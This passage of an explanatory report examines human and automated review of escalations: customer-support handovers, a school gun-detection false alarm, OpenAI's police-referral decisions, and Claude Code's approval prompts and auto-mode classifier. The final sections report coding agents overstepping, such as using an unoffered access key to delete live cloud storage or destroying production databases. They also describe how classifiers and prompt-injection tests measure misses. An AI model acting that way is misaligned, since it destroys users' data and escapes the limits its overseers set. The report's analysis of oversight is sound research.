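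Alibaba's supervisors were also reading text, so they had no tone of voice to go on, but typed messages tend to contain more words than "yes" or "no". Wang and colleagues later used a newer Alibaba model to score customers' negative feelings throughout each chat, and its labels matched human raters' 87% of the time. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports lower agreement, about 60%, between automated and human ratings of subjective qualities such as empathy and frustration. The AI agent in that study still made its handovers with precision and recall above 90%, so a system may not need to read emotions well to route most customers correctly.

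The direct test would vary the alarm's threshold at random and compare all the customers in each group, including those who never triggered it. None of the newer field studies did this. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It describes tests of successive versions of an agent that answers questions about card deliveries at the bank Nubank. Later versions could detect frustration and escalate proactively. Customer satisfaction with the agent, scored by how likely people were to recommend the service, rose by 37 points and came within 10 points of the score for expert staff.

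But those versions also gained other abilities, including ordering a replacement card without human help, and Gupta and colleagues didn't measure the effect of detecting frustration separately. They also point out that an agent can raise satisfaction by passing frustrated customers to people and keeping the easy cases. In debt management, which they considered the hardest area, their agent still scored 23.6 points below the staff.

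Other companies have cut human involvement without an obvious loss of quality. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned customers of a referral programme to a new agent or an older bot. The new agent raised the share of conversations closed without a human operator from 63.3% to 80.8%, and repeat contact within 48 hours fell from 34.1% to 28.9%. Expert reviewers found at least one error in 9.3% of the new agent's conversations they checked, against 25.9% of the older bot's. But both groups started with a machine, so the experiment didn't compare either system with a person.

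*Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) describes a system that defers to an operator when its confidence is too low, so the handover can happen before a mistake reaches the customer. The system cut operators' active time by 39% without reducing support quality. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a change at Airbnb that made escalation a separate, explicit decision by the model. The share of replies that escalated a case fell from 5.6% to 3.1%, while the number of customers handed to a person stayed roughly the same. A company that evaluates its escalation system by how often the software proposes a handover may therefore learn little about how many customers get one.

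Even a planned handover to people can fail to make up fully for starting with AI. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that AI debt collectors were much worse than human ones at persuading borrowers to pay. Switching to human callers six days after a missed payment closed much of the gap, but a year later, borrowers whom the AI had called first had still repaid 1% less of the original late payment and were more likely to miss later ones.

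## Staff review of alerts that could lead to a police call: Baltimore County schools and OpenAI

A needless handover at Alibaba took up a few minutes of a worker's time. Mistakes are more serious when escalation means calling the police, because officers can point guns at someone harmless after a false alarm, and people can die if a real danger is missed. In 2025, school safety staff in Baltimore County, Maryland, correctly dismissed an alert, but police came anyway. The same year, staff at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reviewed a worrying account, and the company did not tell the police about the user, who killed eight people eight months later.

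In both cases, software raised the alert and people decided how to respond. If every alert had gone straight to the police, officers would have reached the Baltimore County student sooner, but they would also have heard about the ChatGPT user. Reviewers who filter out false alerts spare people the consequences, but they can also hold back a true alert.

### A cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

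Baltimore County's public schools use software called Omnilert to search images from about 7,000 school cameras for guns. On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating Doritos outside Kenwood High School after football practice when the software misidentified the bag as a gun.

Omnilert's monitoring team looked at the image first, according to The Baltimore Banner. The team thought it closely resembled a gun and forwarded it to the school district within seconds. The first human reviewers therefore missed the error, which the district's safety staff then caught. People disagree about how hard the image was to judge. A company spokesperson said it looks like a gun to most people even when they know it isn't one. Allen, who saw it when the police showed it to him, said it looked like a bag of chips. The company declined to share the image.

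East County Times' *BCPS Omnilert Mistakens Kenwood Student’s Bag of Chips for Gun* includes a joint statement from the district and the county police that gives the times of events. The statement and the newspaper's account together show what each person knew.

| Who | What reached them | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Omnilert's monitoring team | The camera image | Forwarded it as a likely gun |
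| Two district safety officials and a school-safety facilitator with the county police | The alert, at 7:04 p.m. | Cancelled it at 7:05–7:06 |
| The principal | The alert, for awareness | Reported it to the school's police officer at 7:17 |
| The school's police officer | The principal's report | Called the local precinct, because it was after school hours |
| Precinct officers | A report of a suspicious person with a weapon | Arrived at 7:23 |

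Several officers pointed their guns at Allen, handcuffed him and searched him. His grandfather counted eight guns.

### How an awareness notice became a route to the police

Under the district's procedure, its Department of School Safety either validates an alert and calls the police or cancels it. Principals and other school staff receive the same alerts, but only for awareness. The district expected them not to act on an alert about a possible gun, which is a lot to ask of a principal who can call a police officer.

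The district says these notices include cancellations. Its spokesperson, Gboyinde Onijala, said the principal did not know the security office had cleared the alert. Eleven minutes passed between the cancellation and the principal's report, and nobody seems to have confirmed in that time that she had read the notice.

The procedure was also unclear. Onijala, the district's spokesperson, first said the principal had followed protocol by alerting the school's police officer. She later said administrators are expected to work directly with the central security staff. Since she got this wrong even after the event, a principal could easily make the same mistake while handling an alert.

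The cancellation could still have stopped the response after 7:17. One of the three people who dismissed the alert worked with the county police, the same force that sent the officers. But the timeline doesn't record the school's officer or the precinct checking with the safety office. Along the way, a camera alert that reviewers had dismissed had also become a report of a suspicious person with a weapon, which sounds like an eyewitness account. If the officers had known where the report came from, they would probably have approached Allen differently.

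A second route to the police can be useful because it can catch a real warning that the main reviewers wrongly dismiss. Suppose the safety office dismisses 2% of real guns and passes on 5% of harmless alerts, while a principal, with less training, dismisses 10% and passes on 30%. If either can bring in the police and their mistakes are independent, they will both miss a real gun only 0.2% of the time. But about a third of harmless alerts will lead to a police response, compared with 5% if the safety office decides alone. When nearly all alerts are harmless, that means many more unnecessary police responses for each additional gun caught.

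The principal's call didn't offer even that protection. She passed on the alert without knowing that the safety office had dismissed it, so her call did not reflect a different judgment of the evidence. It only repeated the camera alert, whereas a principal who had seen a student with a gun would have given the police new information.

### What the district changed

Julian Jones, a county councilman and former fire chief, called for a review of the procedures. The Baltimore Banner reported the following week that the district and the police had examined the incident with him and that he commended their response. They agreed that staff should be retrained every year. Administrators with a concern about an alert are to contact the executive director of school safety or the executive director of schools, and the police department would remind its school officers what to do after hours.

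These changes deal with the immediate cause by giving a worried principal someone better to call, but they depend on her remembering the rule when she thinks a student may be armed. The announced changes do not require her to acknowledge a cancellation or the precinct to check with the safety office before sending officers.

Charles County, also in Maryland, avoids the problem by sending Omnilert alerts only to its security team, which decides whether to call the police. Jason Stoddard, who runs school safety there, argues that principals are not security experts and that limiting recipients prevents miscommunication. In most cases his team can send the principal a picture of the student, ask who it is and call the parents if, for example, the student was playing with a toy weapon.

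Stoddard said his district had had no false positives. His toy-weapon example suggests that he may not count alerts that his team resolves quietly, so his statement isn't good evidence that the software makes fewer mistakes there. Restricting alerts also has a drawback, because when the gun is real, staff in the building could use the two minutes of review to lock doors. A district could keep early alerts for that purpose while making clear that only the safety office calls the police about them.

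### The ChatGPT account

A better picture could settle whether Allen was holding a gun, but OpenAI's reviewers had the harder task of predicting what a person might do.

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported later that month that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June without referring her to the police.

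In a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, OpenAI vice president O'Leary (2026) described how the company had handled the case. An automated system detected the user's account, and human reviewers then decided whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it to the police because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

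That threshold requires a threat to be both credible, meaning that the person might really carry it out, and imminent, meaning that they might do so soon. TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* quotes similar wording from OpenAI, under which reviewers could refer "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". A threat to attack in eight months can be credible without being imminent. In this case, even a reviewer who knew when the attack would come might have had to conclude that it was not imminent.

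Waiting for a threat to become imminent makes sense if someone is still watching. A doctor may reasonably leave a doubtful finding alone if the patient is coming back in six months. But OpenAI banned the account, so it could no longer follow what the user did. She opened a second account, which the company's system for detecting repeat violators failed to link to her. OpenAI found it only after her name became public. The detection interval was long, about eight months, but after the ban the company had no working way to use it.

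Nobody knows whether a referral would have prevented the attack. Police might have found too little to act on. A referral only moves a case to the next check, which can also fail. LBC's *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears* notes that the killer of three girls in Southport in 2024 had been referred three times to Prevent, the British government's anti-terrorism programme. The Southport Inquiry, which is investigating the murders, found that someone could and should have stopped him.

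### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible. Staff can identify a risk of imminent violence even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental-health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. She said that under the new criteria OpenAI would refer to police the account it had banned in June 2025.

This is an admission that the old threshold was too high for the case, but it doesn't show how well the new one works. OpenAI reached that judgment knowing what the user had done. In a fairer test, reviewers who don't recognise the case would read the original file mixed with similar ones from users who never hurt anyone, all with names removed, and say which they would refer.

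O'Leary wrote her letter 16 days after the shooting and dated the work on the criteria to "several months" before the letter, so OpenAI seems to have begun loosening its criteria before the attack. If so, it might have caught the case by rechecking accounts it had recently banned for violence. She did not mention any such search. A new threshold normally applies to new alerts, so cases a company closed before lowering its threshold can stay closed unless somebody reopens them.

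OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the process as of April. Automated systems flag an account, and trained staff read the conversation in context and look for patterns over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or ask for a more detailed review. The cases that look most serious go to a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria to assess the risk. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. Because the standard still uses the words "imminent" and "credible", much depends on how flexibly staff interpret them.

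### Who decided not to call the police

OpenAI employees disagreed about when to notify the police. Mint, summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes a meeting in the summer of 2025 at which staff from several departments reviewed about 10 cases to settle the criteria. Investigators wanted to notify the police far more often than the 15 to 30 times a year then typical. The legal team argued for more user privacy, reportedly echoing the views of chief executive Sam Altman.

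The staff discussed a Tennessee student whom OpenAI had reported for apparently planning a school shooting, and a Texas teenager who had role-played one in detail. OpenAI's leaders decided not to report the teenager. The teenager has committed no violence that employees know of, but that doesn't prove the decision was right.

In the Tumbler Ridge case, according to the same account, OpenAI employees saw signs of possible real-world violence and urged the company to alert the police, but its leaders declined. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports that the province's lawsuit alleges that reviewers found a credible risk and recommended a referral, but leaders refused because the case did not meet a "higher threshold". The two accounts agree, but they may rely on some of the same people, so they are not two independent confirmations.

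NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* describes 30 complaints filed in September 2026 by other plaintiffs, who were at the school. They allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, overruled the investigators. They say the decision came from the team's head, Chris Lehane, or someone in his chain of command, and that Altman ratified it. One complaint states this "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but cannot yet prove.

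Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision or that investigators reported to him. Kwon also denied that political or public-relations concerns played any part. The investigators and the legal department both report to Kwon. In the remarks NPR quotes, he did not say whether the investigators had recommended a referral. Brian Fishman, who leads OpenAI's policy on strategic risks, told the Southport Inquiry that experts in the legal team make the judgment calls, according to a summary in HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*.

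The answer affects what OpenAI should fix. If the investigators recommended a referral and somebody above them refused, the people closest to the evidence judged the danger correctly but lacked the authority to act. Rewriting the criteria would then help less than letting investigators refer cases themselves, or requiring anyone who overrules them to record the reasons, as Allegheny County required of supervisors who overrode a mandatory investigation. If the investigators themselves thought the case fell short of the threshold for referral, the threshold was the problem.

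In Baltimore County, the harm occurred because somebody outside the authorised office could reach the police, but at OpenAI a second route to the police might have helped. By the plaintiffs' account, OpenAI's investigators had read the conversations and reached their own conclusion, whereas the Baltimore County principal was repeating an alert. That difference is a reason to let people who have examined the evidence escalate even if their superiors disagree, but not people who have only received a notification. This rule would still produce more false alarms than requiring everyone to agree.

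Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, thinks the company should not make the decision alone. He told NPR that the only people looking at safety systems are the people who make money from them, and he favours requiring companies to report violent threats. Such a rule would limit executives' power to overrule staff, but someone would still have to decide which conversations count as threats.

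### The court record to December 2026

The courts have not yet decided any of these claims. Seven families sued in San Francisco in April 2026, and the 30 further complaints followed in September. On 21 September, British Columbia and the local school district sued OpenAI and Altman on eight counts, including negligence. The province's case centres on a duty to warn. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, notes that no court has ever applied this duty to an AI company. OpenAI's privacy policy allowed, but did not require, the company to give users' data to the authorities to protect the public.

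OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the families' first seven lawsuits, arguing that British Columbia was the better place to hear them. A Canadian court would probably award much less, according to The Standard's *British Columbia sues OpenAI in US court over Canada school shooting*. Asked about the venue, the province's attorney general said that the decision not to report happened in California. In November the province argued that its own case should stay there because the chat logs and OpenAI's internal review records are in the United States (Capriel, 2026, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*).

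In a separate inquiry, British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to hand over information about its policies and its applications' interactions with the user. OpenAI has challenged the order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (October 2026).

On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the user's chat logs secret, but allowed limited redactions, for example of instructions for making weapons. OpenAI had argued that disclosure could harm the Canadian police investigation. The police took no position before the court, and the province opposed secrecy, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). The judge set 8 December for filing the public versions of the complaints. She considers it a central issue how ChatGPT responded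 to someone who identified herself as a minor struggling with her mental health, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

Her order concerned public access, not whether OpenAI was negligent. The conversations may help outsiders judge how alarming the account looked in June 2025, but they can't show who recommended or refused a referral. The internal review records or testimony from the people involved might show that.

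In April, Altman apologised to the people of Tumbler Ridge, writing that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". The apology doesn't settle whether the decision was unreasonable given what staff knew.

### The case for a high threshold

It is harder to write a rule that would have flagged this user without also flagging a great many harmless people than to conclude after the massacre that OpenAI should have reported her. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, according to O'Leary. Some of them write violent fiction, ask about attacks in the news or vent anger they will never act on.

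Suppose staff review 10,000 accounts that software has flagged for violence, and 10 belong to people who will attack someone. If the reviewers refer 80% of those 10 to the police and only 2% of the others, they will report 8 dangerous people and about 200 harmless ones. Even very good reviewers can therefore refer mostly harmless people.

The threshold for escalation should rise with the harm that escalating can do, and calling the police can do far more harm than asking a manager. Mint reports that OpenAI worried about the distress to a young person and their family when officers arrive unannounced. The Baltimore County case shows that this concern is realistic. Allen's ordeal ended quickly, but he told the newspaper that he would stay indoors after practice from then on.

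Reports can also have lasting consequences. OpenAI passed information about a Brazilian farmer to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's justice ministry. Police accused the man of discussing plans to kill his young son and attack officers (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). He spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, as in Baltimore, the police may not have received context that could have changed their interpretation.

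Privacy would matter even if every officer behaved perfectly. People tell a chatbot things they would not tell anyone else. If people with frightening thoughts expect OpenAI to report them to the police, they may stop telling ChatGPT about those thoughts, and then it can't direct them to help. How often this would happen is unknown.

The least convincing argument for a high reporting threshold is that the police couldn't cope with more reports. YouTube's UK policy chief told the Southport Inquiry that the authorities would be "inundated" if his company reported all the hate speech it removed. Lawyers for the Tumbler Ridge families allege that OpenAI stayed silent partly because reporting one case would mean reporting thousands. Even several thousand reports a year, spread over many countries, would be few compared with the 126,597 reports of child sexual exploitation that OpenAI sent to an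 American clearing house in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. The comparison doesn't show that reports about violence would be as reliable, because staff can often identify illegal images without predicting anyone's behaviour. But it suggests that volume alone is not a good reason for a high threshold when there is a body to sort the reports.

The strongest objections concern armed police and lasting accusations, so a gentler form of escalation, such as Charles County's call to a parent, could justify a lower threshold. OpenAI can similarly notify parents if a teenager whose account is linked to theirs breaks its rules on violent threats, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. This helps only if the parent is able to act. For users without linked accounts, a local mental-health or threat-assessment team, where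 one exists, might be a better first contact than the police.

### From 15 referrals a year to 200 in a quarter

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. At that pace it would make over 800 in a year, at least 27 times the 15 to 30 that the Wall Street Journal reported. The company now seems to escalate much more readily, but growth in users or better detection could explain some of the rise.

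Neither figure measures how good the decisions are. Suppose 50 of the 200 referrals concern people who would otherwise have attacked someone, and the other 150 concern harmless people. The miss rate depends on how many dangerous people OpenAI did not refer, which the number of referrals doesn't show. If there were 10, OpenAI missed 10 of 60 dangerous people, or 17%. If there were 150, it missed 150 of 200, or 75%.

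The false alarm rate depends on how many harmless accounts the staff examined. If they wrongly referred 150, the rate is 1.5% if they examined 10,000 and 15% if they examined 1,000. Rijo notes that OpenAI has not published the number of accounts or conversations behind its figure, or said how many referrals led to arrests or charges.

Arrests would help only a little in judging whether referrals were necessary, because a successful referral prevents the violence that would have shown it was needed. 박 (2026), in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*, describes a Florida man whom police arrested after OpenAI reported his stated plan to kill a former girlfriend. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, which is good evidence that the referral was justified. But his lawyer said he owned no guns, and nobody can know whether he would have carried out the plan.

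Missed dangers are also harder to count than missed cancers. The Swedish researchers could wait two years to see which women developed a tumour. A dangerous person whom nobody reports may never attack, because a friend steps in or their life improves, and may then look like someone who was always harmless. Counting attacks by people whose accounts staff had reviewed therefore gives only the minimum number of misses.

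OpenAI could still publish more than it does. It could check the names of known attackers against accounts it had reviewed and dismissed, and report how many matches it finds. It could ask police what they found after each referral. It could also give the same anonymised cases to separate reviewers and measure how often they agree, since the dispute over those 10 cases in 2025 suggests that people interpreted the threshold differently.

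OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027 and every six months after that. It says the reports will cover how well its safeguards work, but it has not committed to publishing referral counts by country or the number of accounts it bans.

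## Approval prompts for coding agents and the classifier that replaced them

OpenAI's reviewers saw only the accounts that software had already flagged. Programmers who use AI agents have had the more tedious job of approving nearly everything the agents do, sometimes hundreds of times a day. In August 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began using a second model to handle most of these approvals.

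### What an approval prompt asks

A coding agent is a language model that can work on a software project by itself. If a programmer asks it to fix a failing test, it reads files, edits some of them, runs the test again and repeats this until the test passes or the agent gives up. It does much of this through commands, lines of text that tell a computer to install a package, copy a folder or delete a database. The agent often has the same access as the user, so a bad command can destroy anything the user could.

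Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for approval by default before most commands, file edits and network connections. The prompt shows the proposed action, and the user allows or refuses it. The user has little time to catch a mistake after approving, because a command can finish within seconds.

The user has to judge what the command will do and whether they wanted it, and the text of the command may not be enough to tell. A prompt to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but the script could contain anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which gives this example, analyzes 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 of those the user had turned the prompts off, and in 31 the user had approved a prompt that didn't show what would happen to the files. Some reports fell into both groups.

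Mitchell and colleagues warned that users stop reading permission requests, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove fatigue, because if one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of commands.

The steps users take to avoid the prompts are better evidence. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had turned off permission checks at some point or told Claude Code not to ask again about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. In a small study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they chose "Always Allow" simply to get rid of prompts.

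Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners about permissions. Of these, 47.7% reported reading requests carefully, 20.6% approving by default, and 33.6% becoming less careful over time. But 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Skimming harmless requests and reading risky ones would be a sensible use of limited attention if people can tell them apart at a glance.

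### What the second model judges

In auto mode, a separate classifier model reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans from 14 August 2026. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* page, newer versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan.

The agent can mostly read files and edit them inside the project folder without the classifier's approval, but most commands, network requests and changes elsewhere need it. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier receives mainly the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision.

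The classifier has to decide whether an action is dangerous and, if so, whether the user authorised it. By default it blocks actions such as permanently deleting files that existed before the session, changing live systems and sending sensitive data outside the project. A general request doesn't count as permission for a drastic step. If a user says "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code), the agent isn't allowed to delete a batch of them from the shared server, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

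When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer alternative or asks the user. Claude Code goes back to prompting the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Users can also approve a blocked action or write rules that always require a prompt for certain commands.

The user may hear about actions the classifier blocked but gets no prompt for the ones it allowed, so they can correct its false alarms but not its misses, unless they happen to be watching the screen. Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, so the user loses some chances to explain what they meant.

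### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands never ran. Anthropic also tested auto mode on the same commands.

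The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the classifier stopped 937 (89.0%). The testers stopped about 17% of commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. Anthropic also reports that the classifier alone stopped 800 commands and the testers alone stopped 6, so both stopped 137 and neither stopped 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
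|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The column for commands that the classifier allowed shows that these people refused 6 of 116, a conditional catch rate of 5.2%. Adding them as a second check after the classifier would raise the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. Multiplying the two miss rates would have predicted about 16 extra catches, because it wrongly treats the two checks as independent, as in the example of Ben and the software in the invoice office.

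Running the classifier after human review cuts the number of commands that get through by a factor of about eight. It stopped 800 of the 910 commands that people approved.

The table also suggests why auto mode sends a blocked action back to the agent instead of to the user. The testers approved 85% of the commands that the classifier blocked. If Claude Code had asked them about each one and they had answered the same way, 800 of the 937 would have run. Users would presumably give more attention to a rare prompt with a warning than to one of many routine prompts, but nobody tested that here.

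### What an attentive reviewer might catch

The study measured people who had been clicking through routine prompts in a test environment. They weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command went wrong. An engineer who reads a command slowly because it will change a live database is in a different position. If that engineer could stop half of the 116 commands the classifier missed, the total share stopped would rise to 94.5%. We can't tell from the study whether half is realistic.

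The average may also hide large differences between people. The rate could be 13.6% if everyone read carelessly, or if about one tester in seven read every prompt and caught every danger while the rest read nothing.

Some evidence suggests that attention would not be enough. Testers stopped 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed. If their success had depended only on whether they were reading, the two rates should have been about the same. The commands that were hard for the classifier were probably hard for people too. But the classifier allowed only 116 of the commands, so the true rate for that group could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. Anthropic also doesn't say how many distinct commands it used. If there were only a few, one unusually obscure command could account for the gap.

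The fall from 17% to 5% fits what Bainbridge wrote about watching for rare events. But testers who click quickly also get through more prompts, so those who reached 50 may have been less careful from the start. Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor chose when the dangerous command would appear. Knowing this would help to separate the two explanations.

The published results also omit the testers' false alarm rate. A reviewer who refused everything would have stopped all 1,053 commands and been useless.

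Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading bank transactions, went beyond what the user had asked for. People who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of these seven actions and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required.

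That is more than four times the rate in Anthropic's study, but the task was much easier. The prompts described each action in plain language, there were only 18 of them, and more than a third were suspect. People can evidently do better than 13.6% when they understand what they are approving and haven't already approved 50 other actions.

A second group in Yan's experiment saw fewer prompts, because a model handled eight of the required actions and asked about the other ten, including all seven that overstepped. Reducing the number of prompts did not by itself make people stricter about the rest. This group blocked 53.9% of the seven, no better than the people who were asked about every action. Some may have welcomed the extra help, since 84% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight.

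### The 17% miss rate and misjudged consent

Anthropic was testing its own product, on planted commands that it describes as clearly dangerous. For an earlier, smaller test, its engineers collected 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to overstep while working for Anthropic employees. The classifier let 17% of them through, but with so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The classifier now runs on a newer model, so its current rate may differ.

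In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, a user might ask the agent to clean up a proposed code change without mentioning that this could overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every rewrite it tried outweighed the benefits.

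Some of these cases were collected because an employee had refused the action, so at least a few people were reading their prompts. The classifier may have allowed actions that they had stopped. Anthropic acknowledged that for someone who carefully approves every action, auto mode is "arguably a regression".

The miss rate also depends on how many needless interruptions are acceptable. The classifier has two stages, a quick filter that leans towards blocking and a slower review of whatever the filter flags. The filter alone missed 6.6% of the real cases but would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the review cut the false alarm rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. Anthropic accepted more misses so that people could leave the agent running.

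Its comparison of real sessions looks more favourable. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, and the result depends on which sessions the systems flagged. For example, if 10 sessions of each kind caused serious harm, but the systems flagged 160 manual sessions and 420 in auto mode, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though harm was equally common.

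Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems that serve real customers) themselves. That advice is consistent with both of Anthropic's tests. The classifier is much better than a tired user but can still miss a sizeable share of real overreach, so careful human review is worth the time when the possible damage is severe.

### Tests by outsiders

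Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested an early version of auto mode on requests that were deliberately vague about which files or systems the agent could touch. Auto mode allowed 81.0% of the unacceptable actions. More than a third of all actions were edits inside the project, which auto mode allows without consulting the classifier, but even among the actions the classifier did judge, it missed 70.3% of the unacceptable ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues say this doesn't contradict the 17%, because their tasks were much harder than ordinary use. As in the real cases, the difficulty was in working out what the user had agreed to. A clarifying question would often settle that, but auto mode unfortunately discourages asking one.

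*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a different limit, which is that anyone who reads only the command may be unable to tell what it will do. The same command to clear out old build files may delete only temporary files in one project but the source code in another, depending on instructions stored in the project.

Wu and colleagues ran auto mode on 682 tasks that could go wrong in a harmful way, and 14.8% ended in harm. Without any approval step, 19.7% did, though those runs used different software around the agent. In another 102 tasks, the harm came from a tool that the agent's command started rather than from the command itself. Of these, 62.7% ended in harm with auto mode and 71.6% with no approval step. Both the agent and the classifier were other companies' models, so these figures are better evidence about auto mode's design than about the product Anthropic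 sells.

Their alternative runs each command in an isolated copy of the project, lists what changed and then asks a model whether the user would want those changes. When they substituted this for the classifier inside Claude Code, harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0% on the first set and from 62.7% to 6.9% on the second. Including the list also reduced the share of harmless versions of the second set's tasks that their reviewing model blocked, from 61.8% to 1.0%. A person who reads only the command also lacks this list, so better information may help human reviewers more than reminders to concentrate. The method can't undo effects outside the copy, such as a deletion at a cloud provider, so commands with such effects need blocking or simulating during the trial run.

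OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a comparable reviewer called Auto-review. By default, Codex runs in a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and Auto-review judges only requests to go beyond it. Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to test both products against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads. With Auto-review on, attacks against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 5.83% of the time, compared with 19.03% with full access and no reviewer. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode.

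The Claude result is limited evidence of how well the classifier works, because the models resisted nearly all the attacks without it. With permission checks off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. The safety company Apollo Research gave the classifier a harder test using synthetic attacks. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

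In his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that constant approval prompts don't keep people safe. But he points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study, and he wants more independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection. He would rather run agents without access to anything they could seriously damage.

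### When agents damaged live systems

On 24 April 2026 an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles bookings for car-rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the deletion took nine seconds and left some of the firms with no record of customers who were arriving to collect their cars. The agent was Cursor, another company's coding tool, running on Claude Opus 4.6.

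Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* describes an agent that was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its login credentials. The agent tried to fix the problem with an access key that was meant for a limited purpose but gave broad control over the company's cloud storage. It then deleted the storage volume with a single request, which required no confirmation. The backups were on the same volume, and the latest copy elsewhere was months old. The written rules the agent had received did not prevent this, because nothing enforced them.

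A human check could have helped only before the request went out, because afterwards it was too late to stop it, however quickly someone noticed. Auto mode's current rules cover both using credentials the user never offered and deleting stored data, so the classifier might well have blocked the request, but only if it recognised what the request would do.

Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reports a similar accident in July. Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test copy and destroyed it, and the backups restored only part of the data. In a third case, TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes a developer's claim that Claude Code deleted their work. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to a type of link that makes one folder appear inside another. A deletion that follows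 such a link can reach files outside the folder named in the command, so a reviewer could read the command carefully and still miss the danger.

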